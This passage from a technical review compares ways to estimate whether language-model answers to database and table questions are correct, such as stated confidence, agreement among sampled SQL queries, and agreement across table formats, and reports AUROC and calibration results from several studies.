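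Richardson also trained smaller models to check queries, and these had the same difficulty with new databases as rescaling. Their AUROC, averaged over databases, was between 0.766 and 0.798 on databases that appeared in training and between 0.659 and 0.670 on others. GPT-4o, without this training, scored 0.710 on the same measure.

Asking a model to correct its query and then state its confidence worked badly. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose only from 45.1% to 46.8%, yet it gave 99% of the revised queries a confidence of at least 0.9. These confidence scores had an ECE of 0.501 and an AUROC of 0.637. The model had already corrected the faults it found, so it had little basis for giving a low score.

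*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* had GPT-5.1 estimate the probability that its own answer was right, given the question, the queries, up to 20 rows of each result and the written answer. These estimates had an AUROC of 0.805 on Spider, and 0.715 and 0.689 in two runs on BIRD. Agreement among five sampled answers had AUROCs of 0.749, 0.721 and 0.739, in the same order. The unweighted average of the two signals was better than agreement alone in every case, at 0.837, 0.771 and 0.769.

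The wording of the request may matter too. The same system already used a smaller judge, GPT-5 mini, to list faults and missing parts in each answer. A score built from those lists reached only 0.625 on Spider, and 0.578 and 0.625 on BIRD. The two judges are different models, so we can't separate the effect of the request from the effect of model size.

These results for GPT-5.1 depend heavily on how the answers are marked. The labels came from GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, which may share some of GPT-5.1's tendencies, and the researchers work for the company that sells the system. When answers were marked by execution instead, GPT-5.1's estimates scored below agreement in every test, with 0.605 against 0.639 on Spider. Execution marking is strict and rejects correct answers in a different form, such as 0.83 for 83%. The estimates were also poor as probabilities. Their Brier score on Spider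 was 0.0759, worse than the 0.0687 from giving every answer the overall accuracy of 92.6%.

Token probabilities are harder to use with the newest models. Anthropic doesn't provide them, as Richardson notes, which is why Claude had to state its confidence as a number. An open model can still supply probabilities for the finished query, as in the tests by Ramachandran and Sarawagi. Models that reason at length before they answer pose another problem, because they may settle the choice between visits and patients during their reasoning and then write `COUNT(*)` with a probability near 1. Pooling only the query's tokens would miss the doubt in the reasoning. Most of the results above come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and CodeS models, which don't reason in this way, so those results may not carry over to models that do.

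## Agreement among sampled queries

A model that reasons before it writes SQL may count visits in one run and patients in the next. Both queries can have high token probabilities even though they return different numbers. A system can detect this uncertainty by asking the same question several times and measuring how often the answers match. This method doesn't need token probabilities, so it works with any model a developer can call. Maleki and colleagues found it the best of the methods that don't need them.

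### From samples to a score

*ReToolSQL* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The model writes 16 queries for a question at a temperature of 1.2, which makes it choose less likely tokens more often. The system runs every query, discards those that fail or return nothing, and groups the rest into execution classes, each made up of queries with the same result. It returns a query from the largest class and breaks ties in favour of the earliest sample. The largest class's share of the samples can serve as a confidence score.

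Suppose that a model writes 20 queries for the question about patients on ward B. Twelve count distinct patients and return 2, six count visits and return 3, and two leave out the ward and return 4. The classes have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Liu and colleagues test four ways to summarize such shares, where p_C is the share of class C:

```
largest-class share = max p_C               = 0.60
entropy             = −sum of p_C × log p_C = 0.90
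sum of squares      = sum of p_C²           = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46
number of classes                           = 3
```

Entropy is 0 when all samples fall in one class and log 20, or about 3.00, when all 20 differ. Dividing the entropy by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence score, here 0.70. Researchers first used this kind of entropy on prose, where they group answers by meaning and call the measure semantic entropy. The sum of the squared class shares is the probability that two samples drawn at random with replacement fall in the same class. A smaller number of classes also indicates higher confidence.

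The formulas can disagree, as three ways of splitting 20 samples show:

| Split | Largest share | Entropy | Sum of squares | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 8 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 2 |
| 12, 6 and 2 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 3 |
| 12 and eight singles | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.38 | 9 |

The largest share is the same for all three, while the other measures assign the highest confidence to the split of 12 and 8. That ranking seems doubtful, because eight samples that agree on a second answer suggest another reading of the question, whereas eight unrelated results look more like random errors.

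Entropy also ignores which answer the system displays, which matters if the system shows its first answer instead of taking a vote. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* gives an example in which four of five samples agree. The entropy-based score is 0.69 whether the displayed answer is one of the four or the odd one out. The share of samples that match the displayed answer would be 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. In tests with GPT-5.1, the displayed answer was rarely the odd one out, and switching from entropy to this share raised AUROC by less than 0.02.

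### Deciding whether two queries agree

Comparing query results requires rules for when two results match. Row order should count only when a query asks for sorted rows. A strict rule also requires the same columns, while a looser one accepts extra columns and rounds decimals more coarsely. In the GPT-5.1 tests, the looser rule raised the AUROC of entropy by 0.006 to 0.019, about as much as the choice of formula. Under the looser rule, a table of names and ages can match both a list of names and a list of ages, although the two lists don't match each other. The classes therefore depend on how the system forms them, but two ways of forming them differed by at most 0.002 in AUROC.

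Comparing the text of queries takes less computation than comparisons that use the database. Jaccard similarity divides the number of tokens that two queries share by the number that appear in either. If we count only words and the `*`, the two correct ward B queries, with and without a subquery, have a similarity of 0.9. The incorrect query has a similarity of 0.8 to one of them and 0.7 to the other, so the score barely separates correct and incorrect queries. Embeddings, which represent each query as a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, can also fail to separate queries with small but important differences.

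A system can also compare the tables, columns and values that the queries use. This works when one query filters on the wrong column, but it can't distinguish `MIN(admitted)` from `MAX(admitted)`, which use the same column to find a ward's first and latest admissions. FinSQL, an early system described in *A Survey of Text-to-SQL in the Era of LLMs* (2024), grouped queries by their keywords and returned one from the largest group.

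Dave and colleagues call comparison by results the most reliable option and the others cheaper substitutes.

### What the database adds and what it costs

Prose can't be executed like a query, so researchers usually compute its semantic entropy with a small model trained on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tried this on SQL in *Functional Entropy*, using 270 tasks from the LiveSQLBench benchmark and five models from OpenAI and Google. The inference model put nearly all the queries for a question into one group, and entropy had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.58, close to guessing.

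They then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, whether two queries would return the same output for all valid inputs. Entropy over the resulting groups had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.84. When the researchers checked the groups by running the code, over 93% of the members belonged together. Gemini more often made the mistake of separating equivalent queries. It may have done this to as many as 45% of the SQL queries, and such errors make a model look less certain than it is. Bouchard and colleagues recommend running the code wherever a reliable environment exists and using a language model as the judge elsewhere, for example when a database is private.

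Sampling takes most of the compute and time. In the GPT-5.1 tests on BIRD, five answers to one question took 23.4 model calls and about 171,000 input tokens, because the model looked up tables and tried out queries before it answered. With the five samples running in parallel, the median time was 17.8 seconds. Comparing the text of the queries instead of their results would not reduce any of these figures.

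Running the queries adds load on the database, and generated SQL could change data or tie up a server. The GPT-5.1 system had read-only access, and *ReToolSQL* checks every query against safety rules before running it. Long results were also a problem for the GPT-5.1 system, which stored at most 100 rows per result and so could not check whether two longer results of equal length matched.

### Trained confidence models

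Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues presented an early study of agreement for text-to-SQL, *Consistency-based Black-box Uncertainty Quantification for Text-to-SQL*, at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2024. They measured how similar each query was to every other sample, rather than sorting queries into classes, and combined these similarities into a confidence score, in some versions with a small model trained on labelled examples. The scores were better calibrated than those from the closest existing methods, but left room for improvement when a system used them to decide which answers to return.

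The same group published fuller results a year later in *SIMBA UQ* (Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues, 2025). They drew 30 samples per question, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, and compared three ways to combine the similarities. The simplest takes their average. A Bayesian method starts from the overall accuracy and updates it with each similarity. The third trains a random forest, a collection of small decision trees, on half the data and tests it on the other half. The table shows results on Spider for two open models, CodeLlama 34B and Granite 34B Code. The calibration error is a variant of ECE in which every bin holds the same number of answers.

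| Method | AUROC, CodeLlama / Granite | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.53 / 0.65 | 0.654 / 0.632 |
| Average similarity | 0.68 / 0.81 | 0.238 / 0.070 |
| Bayesian | 0.68 / 0.80 | 0.298 / 0.317 |
| Random forest | 0.69 / 0.85 | 0.036 / 0.034 |

Training mostly improved calibration, much as rescaling does. The Bayesian method was poorly calibrated, perhaps because it treats the 29 similarities as independent evidence, even though a query that resembles one member of a group will usually resemble the others.

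On BIRD, the researchers tested six similarity measures with CodeLlama. With a random forest, Jaccard similarity reached an AUROC of 0.78, and two other word-overlap measures and an embedding each reached 0.77. A SQL-specific measure that compares the contents of clauses reached 0.70. A measure that compares only the broad type of query (simple, join or nested) reached 0.57, and *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) also found it the least reliable for SQL.

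None of the six measures compares query results, so these tests can't show whether word overlap could replace running the queries. The models were also weak by current standards. On Spider, the sample with the highest confidence was correct only about 30% of the time under any method that averages or learns from similarities.

### Richardson's comparison on BIRD

Richardson also tested agreement among the eight queries that GPT-4o-mini wrote for each of the 800 BIRD questions. The test used each signal in the table to predict whether the most frequent query was correct.

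| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Largest group with identical text | 0.675 |
| Largest group with the same structure | 0.619 |
| Largest group with the same result | 0.613 |
| Mean token log-probability | 0.669 |
| Similarity between the question and the tables and columns used | 0.553 |
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
| GPT-4o's check of the query | 0.770 |
| GPT-4o and Claude combined | 0.822 |

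Agreement in text beat agreement in results, contrary to what the other evidence suggests. This may be partly because Richardson scored the query with the most frequent text. The largest group of queries with identical text always contains that query, but the largest group with the same result may not, so its size can measure agreement on a different answer. Identical text may also provide extra information about difficulty, because a model has fewer ways to write the query when the question is easy.

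Agreement in text had a similar AUROC in two further tests: 0.641 when GPT-4.1-mini wrote the queries, and 0.618 on 490 multi-table questions from Spider. GPT-4o's check reached 0.712 on the same Spider questions.

The model's mistakes help explain the ranking. Accuracy varied only from 41% to 48% with the number of joins, but it was 27.7% for questions that needed arithmetic. The model often found the right tables but computed the wrong thing. A score based on the choice of tables and columns misses such errors, while a judge that reads the query can catch them.

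For each of three limits on selective risk, Richardson then chose a threshold using half of the questions and measured coverage and risk on the other half. No threshold on text agreement met any of the limits. A fitted combination of all the signals did better.

| Limit on selective risk | Text agreement | All signals combined |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | no valid threshold | 9% coverage, 14% risk |
| 30% | no valid threshold | 27% coverage, 24% risk |
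| 40% | no valid threshold | 58% coverage, 38% risk |

These are observed results, and a threshold that looked safe on one set of questions could do worse on another. Richardson therefore also computed a certificate, a statistical guarantee that fails with a probability of at most 10%. Trying many thresholds raises the chance that one looks safe by luck, so the certificate uses the Bonferroni correction, which splits the 10% among all the thresholds tried. Richardson could certify the combined score only for the 40% limit. The certified threshold had 16% coverage, compared with 58% without the guarantee, and 22% of its answers were wrong. Richardson attributes the weak guarantee to the generator's low accuracy and the amount of calibration data.

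Adding text agreement to GPT-4o's check of the queries lowered its AUROC from 0.770 to 0.754. But in the GPT-5.1 tests, averaging the model's own estimate with agreement in results beat either alone. Whether agreement improves a good judge's estimates may therefore depend on the system and on how it measures agreement.

### How many samples are enough

If the samples are independent and the model produces a class with probability p, the class's share of n samples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is 0.6, the standard error is about 0.22 with 5 samples, 0.11 with 20 and 0.05 with 100, so 5 samples give only a rough estimate of p.

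Anavi, Aisenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tried to predict when further runs would no longer change such an estimate. They ran GPT-4.1 100 times on each of 127 questions, 83 from BIRD's financial database and 44 from two companies. Their measure of consistency differs from the share of the largest execution class. They marked every query correct or incorrect and took the larger group's share:

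```
consistency = max(number correct, number incorrect) / number of runs
```

A question on which all 100 queries are wrong therefore has a consistency of 100%, even if no two queries return the same result. The measure reflects how consistently the model succeeds or fails on a question. Computing it requires knowing whether each query is correct. Anavi and colleagues used reference queries to determine this, but a deployed system would need a judge.

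The researchers counted an estimate as settled if it stayed within five percentage points for the next 30 runs. They trained small models to decide when to stop, based on the number of runs so far, the current consistency and its recent variation. The best model typically missed the first settled run by 8.2 runs, compared with 12.8 for a standard statistical rule that stops once the plausible range for the success rate is narrow enough. The trained method also needed 35% fewer model calls in total. Random errors in 15% of the verdicts barely affected its timing, though a real judge's errors would probably be less random. The researchers trained a separate model for each dataset on questions with 100 marked runs, so the savings have to outweigh the work of training.

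Consistency stabilized within ten runs for only 21% of the questions. Ranking answers takes less precision, because the score only has to separate questions on which the sampled queries disagree from those on which they agree. Bouchard and colleagues found that, in most of their tests, the AUROC with five samples was within 0.01 to 0.02 of the AUROC with ten.

Sampling also improves accuracy, because the system can return the majority answer. *Query and Conquer* (2025) found gains from as few as three samples, which leveled off around 50, and recommended 15 as a good balance between accuracy and computation. Higher temperatures reduced accuracy with few samples but improved it with many, because the queries became more varied.

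### When the samples repeat one error

Voting works if wrong queries return different results from one another. *ReToolSQL* assumes that each wrong query falls into its own class while correct queries share a single class. The GPT-5.1 results in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* show how often this assumption fails. The table counts right and wrong answers by how many of the five samples, including the displayed one, returned the displayed result. The BIRD figures come from the second of two runs.

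| Samples in agreement | BIRD, right / wrong | Accuracy | Spider, right / wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 970 / 107 | 90% | 849 / 40 | 96% |
| 3 | 95 / 35 | 73% | 27 / 7 | 79% |
| 2 or fewer | 110 / 107 | 51% | 34 / 26 | 57% |

Low agreement is a useful warning, since about half of the BIRD answers in the bottom row are wrong. But at least four samples agreed on 43% of all the wrong answers on BIRD and 55% of those on Spider. The samples come from the same model with the same prompt and schema, so whatever causes an error in one tends to cause it in the others.

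The paper describes such a case from a government organization's records of hazardous materials. A user asked how many pounds of water the organization used per year. The model read tables of stored chemicals and returned 329,949 pounds for 2024, and it chose the same tables in repeated runs. Those tables gave the weight of whole products that list water as an ingredient. An expert then explained that "used" meant the water content of the products issued to staff. Using that definition, the system returned 2,619 pounds for fiscal 2024. The two totals cover different periods, and nobody has independently checked the second, but more samples would not have revealed the misunderstanding.

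Repeated errors also occur on easy questions. Richardson found that text agreement had an AUROC of 0.690 on queries with arithmetic, grouping, subqueries or conditional logic, but only 0.638 on simpler ones, where the samples often all made the same error. Agreement worked best on nested subqueries, at 0.804, because the samples visibly differed when the model had difficulty. It reached only 0.584 on questions whose reference query uses `DISTINCT`, the keyword that the ward B question needs.

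A different model may not repeat the error. The 2024 survey describes PET-SQL, a system that has several models vote on the results of their queries. In a recent test of the same idea, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each Spider question once, and the researchers compared its result with GPT-5.1's. Using this comparison to rank answers with equal agreement raised AUROC from 0.749 to 0.800. Disagreement between the models was still weak evidence of an error, since 81% of the GPT-5.1 answers that Claude contradicted were right.

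### Scores that bunch at the top

As models improve, more of their samples agree, so the agreement score distinguishes between fewer answers. At least four of the five GPT-5.1 samples agreed on 76% of the BIRD answers and 90% of the Spider answers. Returning only these answers on Spider would cut selective risk from 7.4% to 4.5%. The only stricter setting requires all five samples to agree, and it would still return every wrong answer on which they do.

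Drawing more samples makes the score finer-grained. Liu and colleagues found that the largest-class share took 7 to 9 distinct values with 10 samples per question and 24 to 46 with 50, depending on the model. With 50 samples, the share of questions whose queries all fell in one class was 2 to 14 percentage points lower. The extra samples help only on questions where the model sometimes writes a query that returns a different result.

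### When different queries share a result

Two queries can also fall in the same class by coincidence. One BIRD question asks how many customers with weekly statements are account owners. The reference query counts accounts, while a GPT-4.1 query that Anavi and colleagues reproduce counts distinct clients, and both return 240. The results would differ if one client owned two such accounts.

Liu and colleagues measured how common such accidents are on Spider. They found 688 pairs of different questions about the same schema whose reference queries return the same result on the one database Spider supplies for that schema. They then ran each pair of queries on a test suite, a set of databases with the same schema but different contents. Only 3 of the 688 pairs returned matching results on every database.

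Queries sampled for one question usually have more in common than queries for different questions, so Liu and colleagues also made small changes to reference queries, such as removing a condition or a `DISTINCT`. They kept 832 altered queries that returned a different result from the original on at least one database in the suite. On the shipped database, 7.0% of these returned the same result as the original.

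Empty results are especially likely to match by accident, because two queries with unrelated mistakes in their conditions may both return nothing. ReToolSQL discards empty results. This would work well on BIRD, where GPT-5.1's answers with an empty final result were right only 6.5% of the time in one run and 3.2% in another. On Spider, 73% of such answers were right, so the same rule would discard many correct queries.

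Accidental matches affect the confidence score more than they affect which query the system chooses. Liu and colleagues formed execution classes once with the shipped database and once with the whole test suite. The system returned the same SQL both times for 97.1% of the answers. Two SQL experts also judged the answers from two models. Measured against their judgments, using the suite raised the AUROC of the confidence score, which is the largest class's share of the sampled queries, by 0.070 for one model and 0.015 for the other. The smaller gain could be due to chance.

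## Confidence when the model answers straight from the table

When a model answers directly from a table, there is no query to run or inspect. The answer is usually a number, a name or a short list, so a system can compare two answers after cleaning up their text. It can also rewrite the table in another format and check whether the answer stays the same.

### From table to text

A language model receives a table as one string of text. Here are the first two hospital visits, without the dates, in the four formats that Voss tested:

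```
Markdown   | visit_id | patient_id | ward |
           |---|---|---|
           | 1 | P07 | A |
           | 2 | P12 | B |

CSV        visit_id,patient_id,ward
           1,P07,A
           2,P12,B

JSON       [{"visit_id": "1", "patient_id": "P07", "ward": "A"},
            {"visit_id": "2", "patient_id": "P12", "ward": "B"}]

HTML       <table>
           <tr><th>visit_id</th><th>patient_id</th><th>ward</th></tr>
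           <tr><td>1</td><td>P07</td><td>A</td></tr>
           <tr><td>2</td><td>P12</td><td>B</td></tr>
           </table>
```

In JSON, every value has its column name beside it. In CSV, Markdown and HTML, the column names appear only once, so to read row 400 of a wide table the model has to keep track of which position belongs to which column. HTML marks where each cell starts and ends, but the tags make the text much longer. The smallest databases in *TQA-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of questions over several tables, take up about 3,730 tokens in CSV, 5,400 in Markdown, 5,750 in JSON and 10,500 in HTML.

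Studies disagree on which table format works best. In *Tabular Representation, Noisy Operators, and Impacts on Table Structure Understanding Tasks* (2023), Markdown scored 18.4 percentage points lower than HTML at looking up columns, but in *TQA-Bench* it was the best format for most models. *Enabling and Analyzing How to Efficiently Extract Information from Hybrid Long Documents* (2023) reports an average accuracy of 69% with CSV and 51% with HTML on long financial documents. HTML probably did worse because its longer tables had to be split more often. The type of question matters too. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) found that JSON helped with lookups but did worse when the model had to compute across several rows in order.

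Average accuracy may depend less on the table's format than it used to. Across five models in *LTEM* (2026), accuracy was 81.2% with HTML and 80.8% with CSV, but 77.7% with LaTeX. Formats with the same average accuracy can still lead to different answers on individual questions. For the four pairs of formats that Voss reports, the answers agreed on only 68% to 73% of the questions.

### Errors in direct reading

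Some errors come from the wording of the question. In a company's accounts, "revenue" may match several rows or columns, and "last two years" has to be matched to the table's headers. *Cost-Effective Numerical QA over Semi-Structured Table* (2026) uses a model to find such phrases and rewrite the question with the exact section and years before the answer is computed.

The model may also find the right cells but combine them wrongly. Voss used a rough automatic classification to sort the wrong answers of four models on WikiTableQuestions. Aggregation errors, such as a wrong count or sum, were the largest group for every model, at 40% to 57%. These shares are approximate, since the category counts add up to more than the number of wrong answers. Llama-3.3-70B answered 74.7% of lookup questions correctly, but only 58.1% of questions that required a count or sum.

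Arithmetic is a weakness because the model has to do it in text. In *Accurate and Regret-aware Numerical Problem Solver for Tabular Question Answering*, Wang, Qi and Gan (2024) show GPT-3.5 Turbo miscalculating the average of a discus thrower's distances, then getting it right by writing a short Python script. *TabTracer* (2026) notes that in a longer calculation, one mistake can carry through to the final answer. More reasoning doesn't always help, because a model that reasons at length may invent table contents, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues in *RoT*.

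Missing values cause errors that are hard to notice. Suppose that three patients stayed for 2 days, 4 days and an unrecorded time. SQL's `AVG` skips the missing value and returns 3. A model that reads the table may treat the blank as zero and answer 2, and a reader can't tell from the answer alone which rule the model followed. Rounding too early or mixing up thousands and millions also produces a plausible number. If the table is too long for the prompt, the system may cut off rows that the answer depends on, as the survey *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (2025) describes.

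### Stated confidence on WikiTableQuestions

Voss compared five confidence scores on 2,000 questions from WikiTableQuestions and 836 from TableBench, using five models from 2024 and 2025. For verbalized confidence, the prompt asked for an answer, a whole number from 0 to 100 and a brief explanation. The results on WikiTableQuestions were:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
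|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 99.5% | 0.234 | 0.522 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 98.5% | 0.292 | 0.543 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.0% | 98.5% | 0.302 | 0.523 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.6% | 95.5% | 0.300 | 0.664 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 88.9% | 0.235 | 0.812 |

GPT-4o was the most accurate model, but its stated confidence was nearly useless for finding its errors because it gave almost every answer more than 95%. Gemini's confidence varied more and was far better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Variation alone doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-4o-mini used the top of the scale even less often than Gemini but ranked answers less well. Gemini's lower scores must also have fallen mostly on wrong answers.

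The ECE values in the table use ten bins and nearly equal the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, as expected when a model is overconfident in every bin. Voss prefers a smoothed ECE, which ranges from 0.345 to 0.638 on the same answers. Smoothing estimates accuracy at each score from answers with similar scores, so it seems unlikely to turn GPT-4o-mini's gap of 0.299 into an error of 0.638. In another setting, *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) found that a smoothed calibration plot mostly agreed with the binned one. The binned values are therefore safer to use.

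Voss also concludes that models are more overconfident on tables than on text, where the paper puts ECE at about 0.10 to 0.15. That range comes from *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which tested older models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on tasks such as arithmetic, common sense and law. Those models also mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%. Because the two papers used different models and questions, comparing their results can't isolate the effect of tables.

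Newer models make fewer mistakes on WikiTableQuestions, which leaves less room for overconfidence. In *STaR*, Zhang and Luo (2025) measured 90.1% accuracy for GPT-5. If a model that accurate always stated 99% confidence, its ECE would be about 0.09 and its AUROC 0.5.

### Multi-Format Agreement

Voss proposes a score called Multi-Format Agreement. The system writes the table in Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV, and asks the same question about each version at temperature 0, which makes the model choose its most likely token at every step. It returns the most common answer, with this confidence:

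```
confidence = formats that give the most common answer / all formats
```

For the question about patients on ward B, the answers might be:

| Format | Answer |
|---|---|
| Markdown | 2 |
| HTML | 3 |
| JSON | 2 |
| CSV | 2 |

The system returns 2 with a confidence of 3/4. If the model took "patients" to mean visits in all four formats, it would return 3 with a confidence of 1. As with repeated samples, agreement can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

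Across Voss's tests, accuracy was above 85% when all four formats agreed and below 40% when fewer than three agreed. On WikiTableQuestions, expected calibration error was lower for format agreement (0.088 to 0.169) than for stated confidence (0.234 to 0.302).

The other three scores were a self-check and two measures of agreement among five samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7. One measure was the share of samples that gave the most common answer, and the other was based on entropy. The table lists AUROC on WikiTableQuestions first, then on TableBench.

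| Model | Stated confidence | Self-check | Format agreement | Sample agreement | Entropy of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.522 / 0.723 | – / 0.768 | 0.782 / – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.543 / 0.675 | – / 0.623 | 0.753 / 0.852 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.523 / 0.697 | 0.568 / 0.624 | 0.737 / 0.776 | 0.752 / 0.854 | 0.753 / 0.858 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.664 / 0.747 | 0.608 / 0.699 | 0.735 / 0.776 | – / 0.828 | – / 0.829 |
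| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.812 / 0.756 | 0.507 / 0.423 | 0.776 / 0.794 | – / 0.814 | – / 0.814 |

Voss concludes that stated confidence and self-checks don't work for table QA and that developers should vary the input or sample several answers instead. The results for Llama and DeepSeek clearly support this. But on WikiTableQuestions, Gemini's stated confidence had a higher AUROC than its format agreement (0.812 against 0.776) and took one call instead of four. On TableBench, GPT-4o's self-check reached 0.768, close to the 0.776 that format agreement reached for Llama and GPT-4o-mini, but there is no agreement score for GPT-4o itself on that benchmark.

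Self-checks can also mislead. Gemini's self-check had an AUROC of 0.423 on TableBench, so it tended to rate wrong answers above correct ones. A model's accuracy doesn't indicate how reliable its self-checks are, so a developer would have to test them on labelled questions before relying on them.

Gaps in the table limit the comparison, since only Llama has results for all five methods on both benchmarks. GPT-4o's format agreement result comes from 500 questions, and its stated confidence result probably does too. The paper gives a sample of 2,000 for stated confidence, but its breakdown of how those answers were marked adds up to only 495.

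Format agreement does better on harder questions, at least for DeepSeek. All four of its answers agreed on 60.7% of the WikiTableQuestions sample, so those questions tied for the top score. On TableBench, they agreed on only 28.9%, which left fewer ties, and AUROC was about 0.10 higher. More accurate models would probably produce more ties, as they do with agreement among sampled queries.

These results don't suggest that ranking answers is harder for tables than for text. Agreement among sampled answers had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 on tables. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reported AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.78 for sample agreement on three sets of text questions, using a model from the GPT-4o family.

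### Comparing format agreement with sampling

Voss reports that format agreement matches sampling at 20% lower cost. On WikiTableQuestions, the difference in AUROC for Llama was about 0.01 and could be due to chance. On TableBench, sampling was ahead by 0.078 for Llama, 0.052 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.020 for Gemini, so the claim of equal performance holds only for Llama on WikiTableQuestions.

Each method also scored its own answers, so part of any difference in AUROC may come from which answers were wrong. Llama's accuracy on WikiTableQuestions was 69.0% with stated confidence, 69.6% with format agreement and 80.4% with the majority of five samples. Sampling's more accurate answers matter more to users than a small difference in AUROC. With sampling, Llama could answer about 73% of the questions at 90% accuracy, but with format agreement it reached only about 80% accuracy when answering 66%.

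The 20% saving is in the number of calls, four instead of five, and does not account for their length. For the smallest databases in *TQA-Bench*, one prompt in each of the four formats takes 25,380 tokens in total. Format agreement therefore uses 6% fewer tokens than five Markdown prompts, which take 27,000, but 36% more than five CSV prompts, which take 18,650. HTML may be unusable for larger inputs, because some of the largest databases in *TQA-Bench* exceed 128,000 tokens in that format. Tables in WikiTableQuestions are much smaller, averaging about 660 tokens.

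Using three formats instead of four reduced Llama's AUROC only slightly, from 0.737 to 0.716, while using two reduced it to 0.671. Which three formats were kept made no statistically significant difference, so a developer could leave out HTML, the longest.

Format agreement may be most useful when combined with sampling. Voss chose weights for the scores on half of Llama's WikiTableQuestions answers and tested them on the other half. Sample agreement alone had an AUROC of 0.742 and format agreement alone had 0.728. Together they reached 0.807, and adding the entropy of the samples raised this to 0.819. The combination takes nine calls, and Voss didn't compare it with nine samples in a single format. But Bouchard and colleagues found that going from five to ten samples usually changed AUROC by no more than 0.02, so the extra calls alone probably don't explain the gain of 0.065 over sample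 agreement. Adding the self-check to format agreement raised AUROC by only 0.007 to 0.013 for three models.

### Adding table size and question complexity

Rescaling can't improve a ranking if it uses only the raw score. Voss therefore extended Platt scaling with features of the table and the question:

```
new score = sigmoid(w0 + w1 × stated confidence + w2 × log(rows)
                    + w3 × log(columns) + ...)
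```

The other features cover the column types, the number of words in the question, and keywords that signal an operation such as counting. With the same stated confidence of 95%, a lookup in a five-row table can therefore receive a higher score than a count over 500 rows. Voss fitted the weights on 1,000 of Llama's answers and tested them on another 1,000.

| Features | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
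| Stated confidence, unscaled | 0.315 | 0.518 |
| Stated confidence, Platt scaling | 0.032 | 0.518 |
| With column types | 0.032 | 0.519 |
| With number of rows and columns | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| With question complexity | 0.034 | 0.596 |
| With all features | 0.031 | 0.619 |

Operation keywords and the number of rows had the most influence, and both lowered the score. Since stated confidence alone ranked Llama's answers barely better than chance, the new score is mostly an estimate of how hard the question is. Answers of 2 and 3 to the ward B question would get the same score if the model stated the same confidence in each. This limits the score's AUROC, but computing the score needs no extra calls. The weights may not suit another organization's tables, because Voss fitted and tested them on the same benchmark.

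### Trust labels and weighted votes

Some systems include a built-in estimate of whether an answer is right. TabLaP, built by Wang and colleagues, produces two answers to each question. One comes from a majority vote among GPT-3.5 answers, and the other is the output of a Python script that GPT-3.5 writes. A small Llama model trained to choose between them picks one. Another reads the question, the table's title and headers, and both answers with their reasoning, and labels the result as trustworthy or not.

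A bandit algorithm then decides whether to accept each "not trustworthy" label. It learns from experience whether accepting or rejecting the label works better, while still occasionally trying the other option. It needs the correct answer after each question to learn, so outside a benchmark it would depend on feedback from users.

Wang and colleagues report that the labels were right for 77.9% of WikiTableQuestions and 53.7% of FTQ, a harder set of questions about Wikipedia tables. The value of the labels becomes clearer next to two trivial rules:

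| Share of labels that are right | WikiTableQuestions | FTQ |
|---|---|---|
| TabLaP's labels | 77.9% | 53.7% |
| Always "trustworthy" | 76.6% | 44.1% |
| Always "not trustworthy" | 23.4% | 55.9% |

The labels are only 1.3 percentage points better than trusting every answer on WikiTableQuestions, and they are worse than trusting none on FTQ. The paper's headline result, a reduction of about 20% in "user regret", compares TabLaP's regret with the error rate of the best competing system, so on WikiTableQuestions most of the reduction comes from TabLaP's more accurate answers. GPT-4o-mini did better as a judge on WikiTableQuestions. When it both selected and labelled the answers, without any training, its labels were right for 75.7% of the questions, while 68.6% of the answers were correct.

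Zhang and Luo use confidence to choose among answers. They trained small Qwen3 models to reason about tables, and had them answer each question eight times. Each chain of reasoning gets a confidence c, which is higher when its tokens had high probabilities and the model had few plausible alternatives at each step. The system groups the chains by final answer and scores each answer a:

```
S(a) = 0.25 × (chains for a / most chains for any answer)
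     + 0.20 × (average c for a / highest average)
     + 0.55 × (highest c for a / highest c overall)
```

Suppose five chains answer 3, with an average confidence of 0.60 and a maximum of 0.70, and three chains answer 2, with an average of 0.75 and a maximum of 0.90. The answer 3 scores 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.43 = 0.84, and the answer 2 scores 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.55 = 0.90. The system returns 2, although most chains answered 3.

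With this selection, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 76.5% to 81.7% on WikiTableQuestions and from 46.1% to 50.0% on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. The baseline seems to be a single sample, so the gain includes any improvement a majority vote would have given. At least one of the eight answers was correct for about 90% of the questions in WikiTableQuestions, so a better selection rule could raise accuracy much further.

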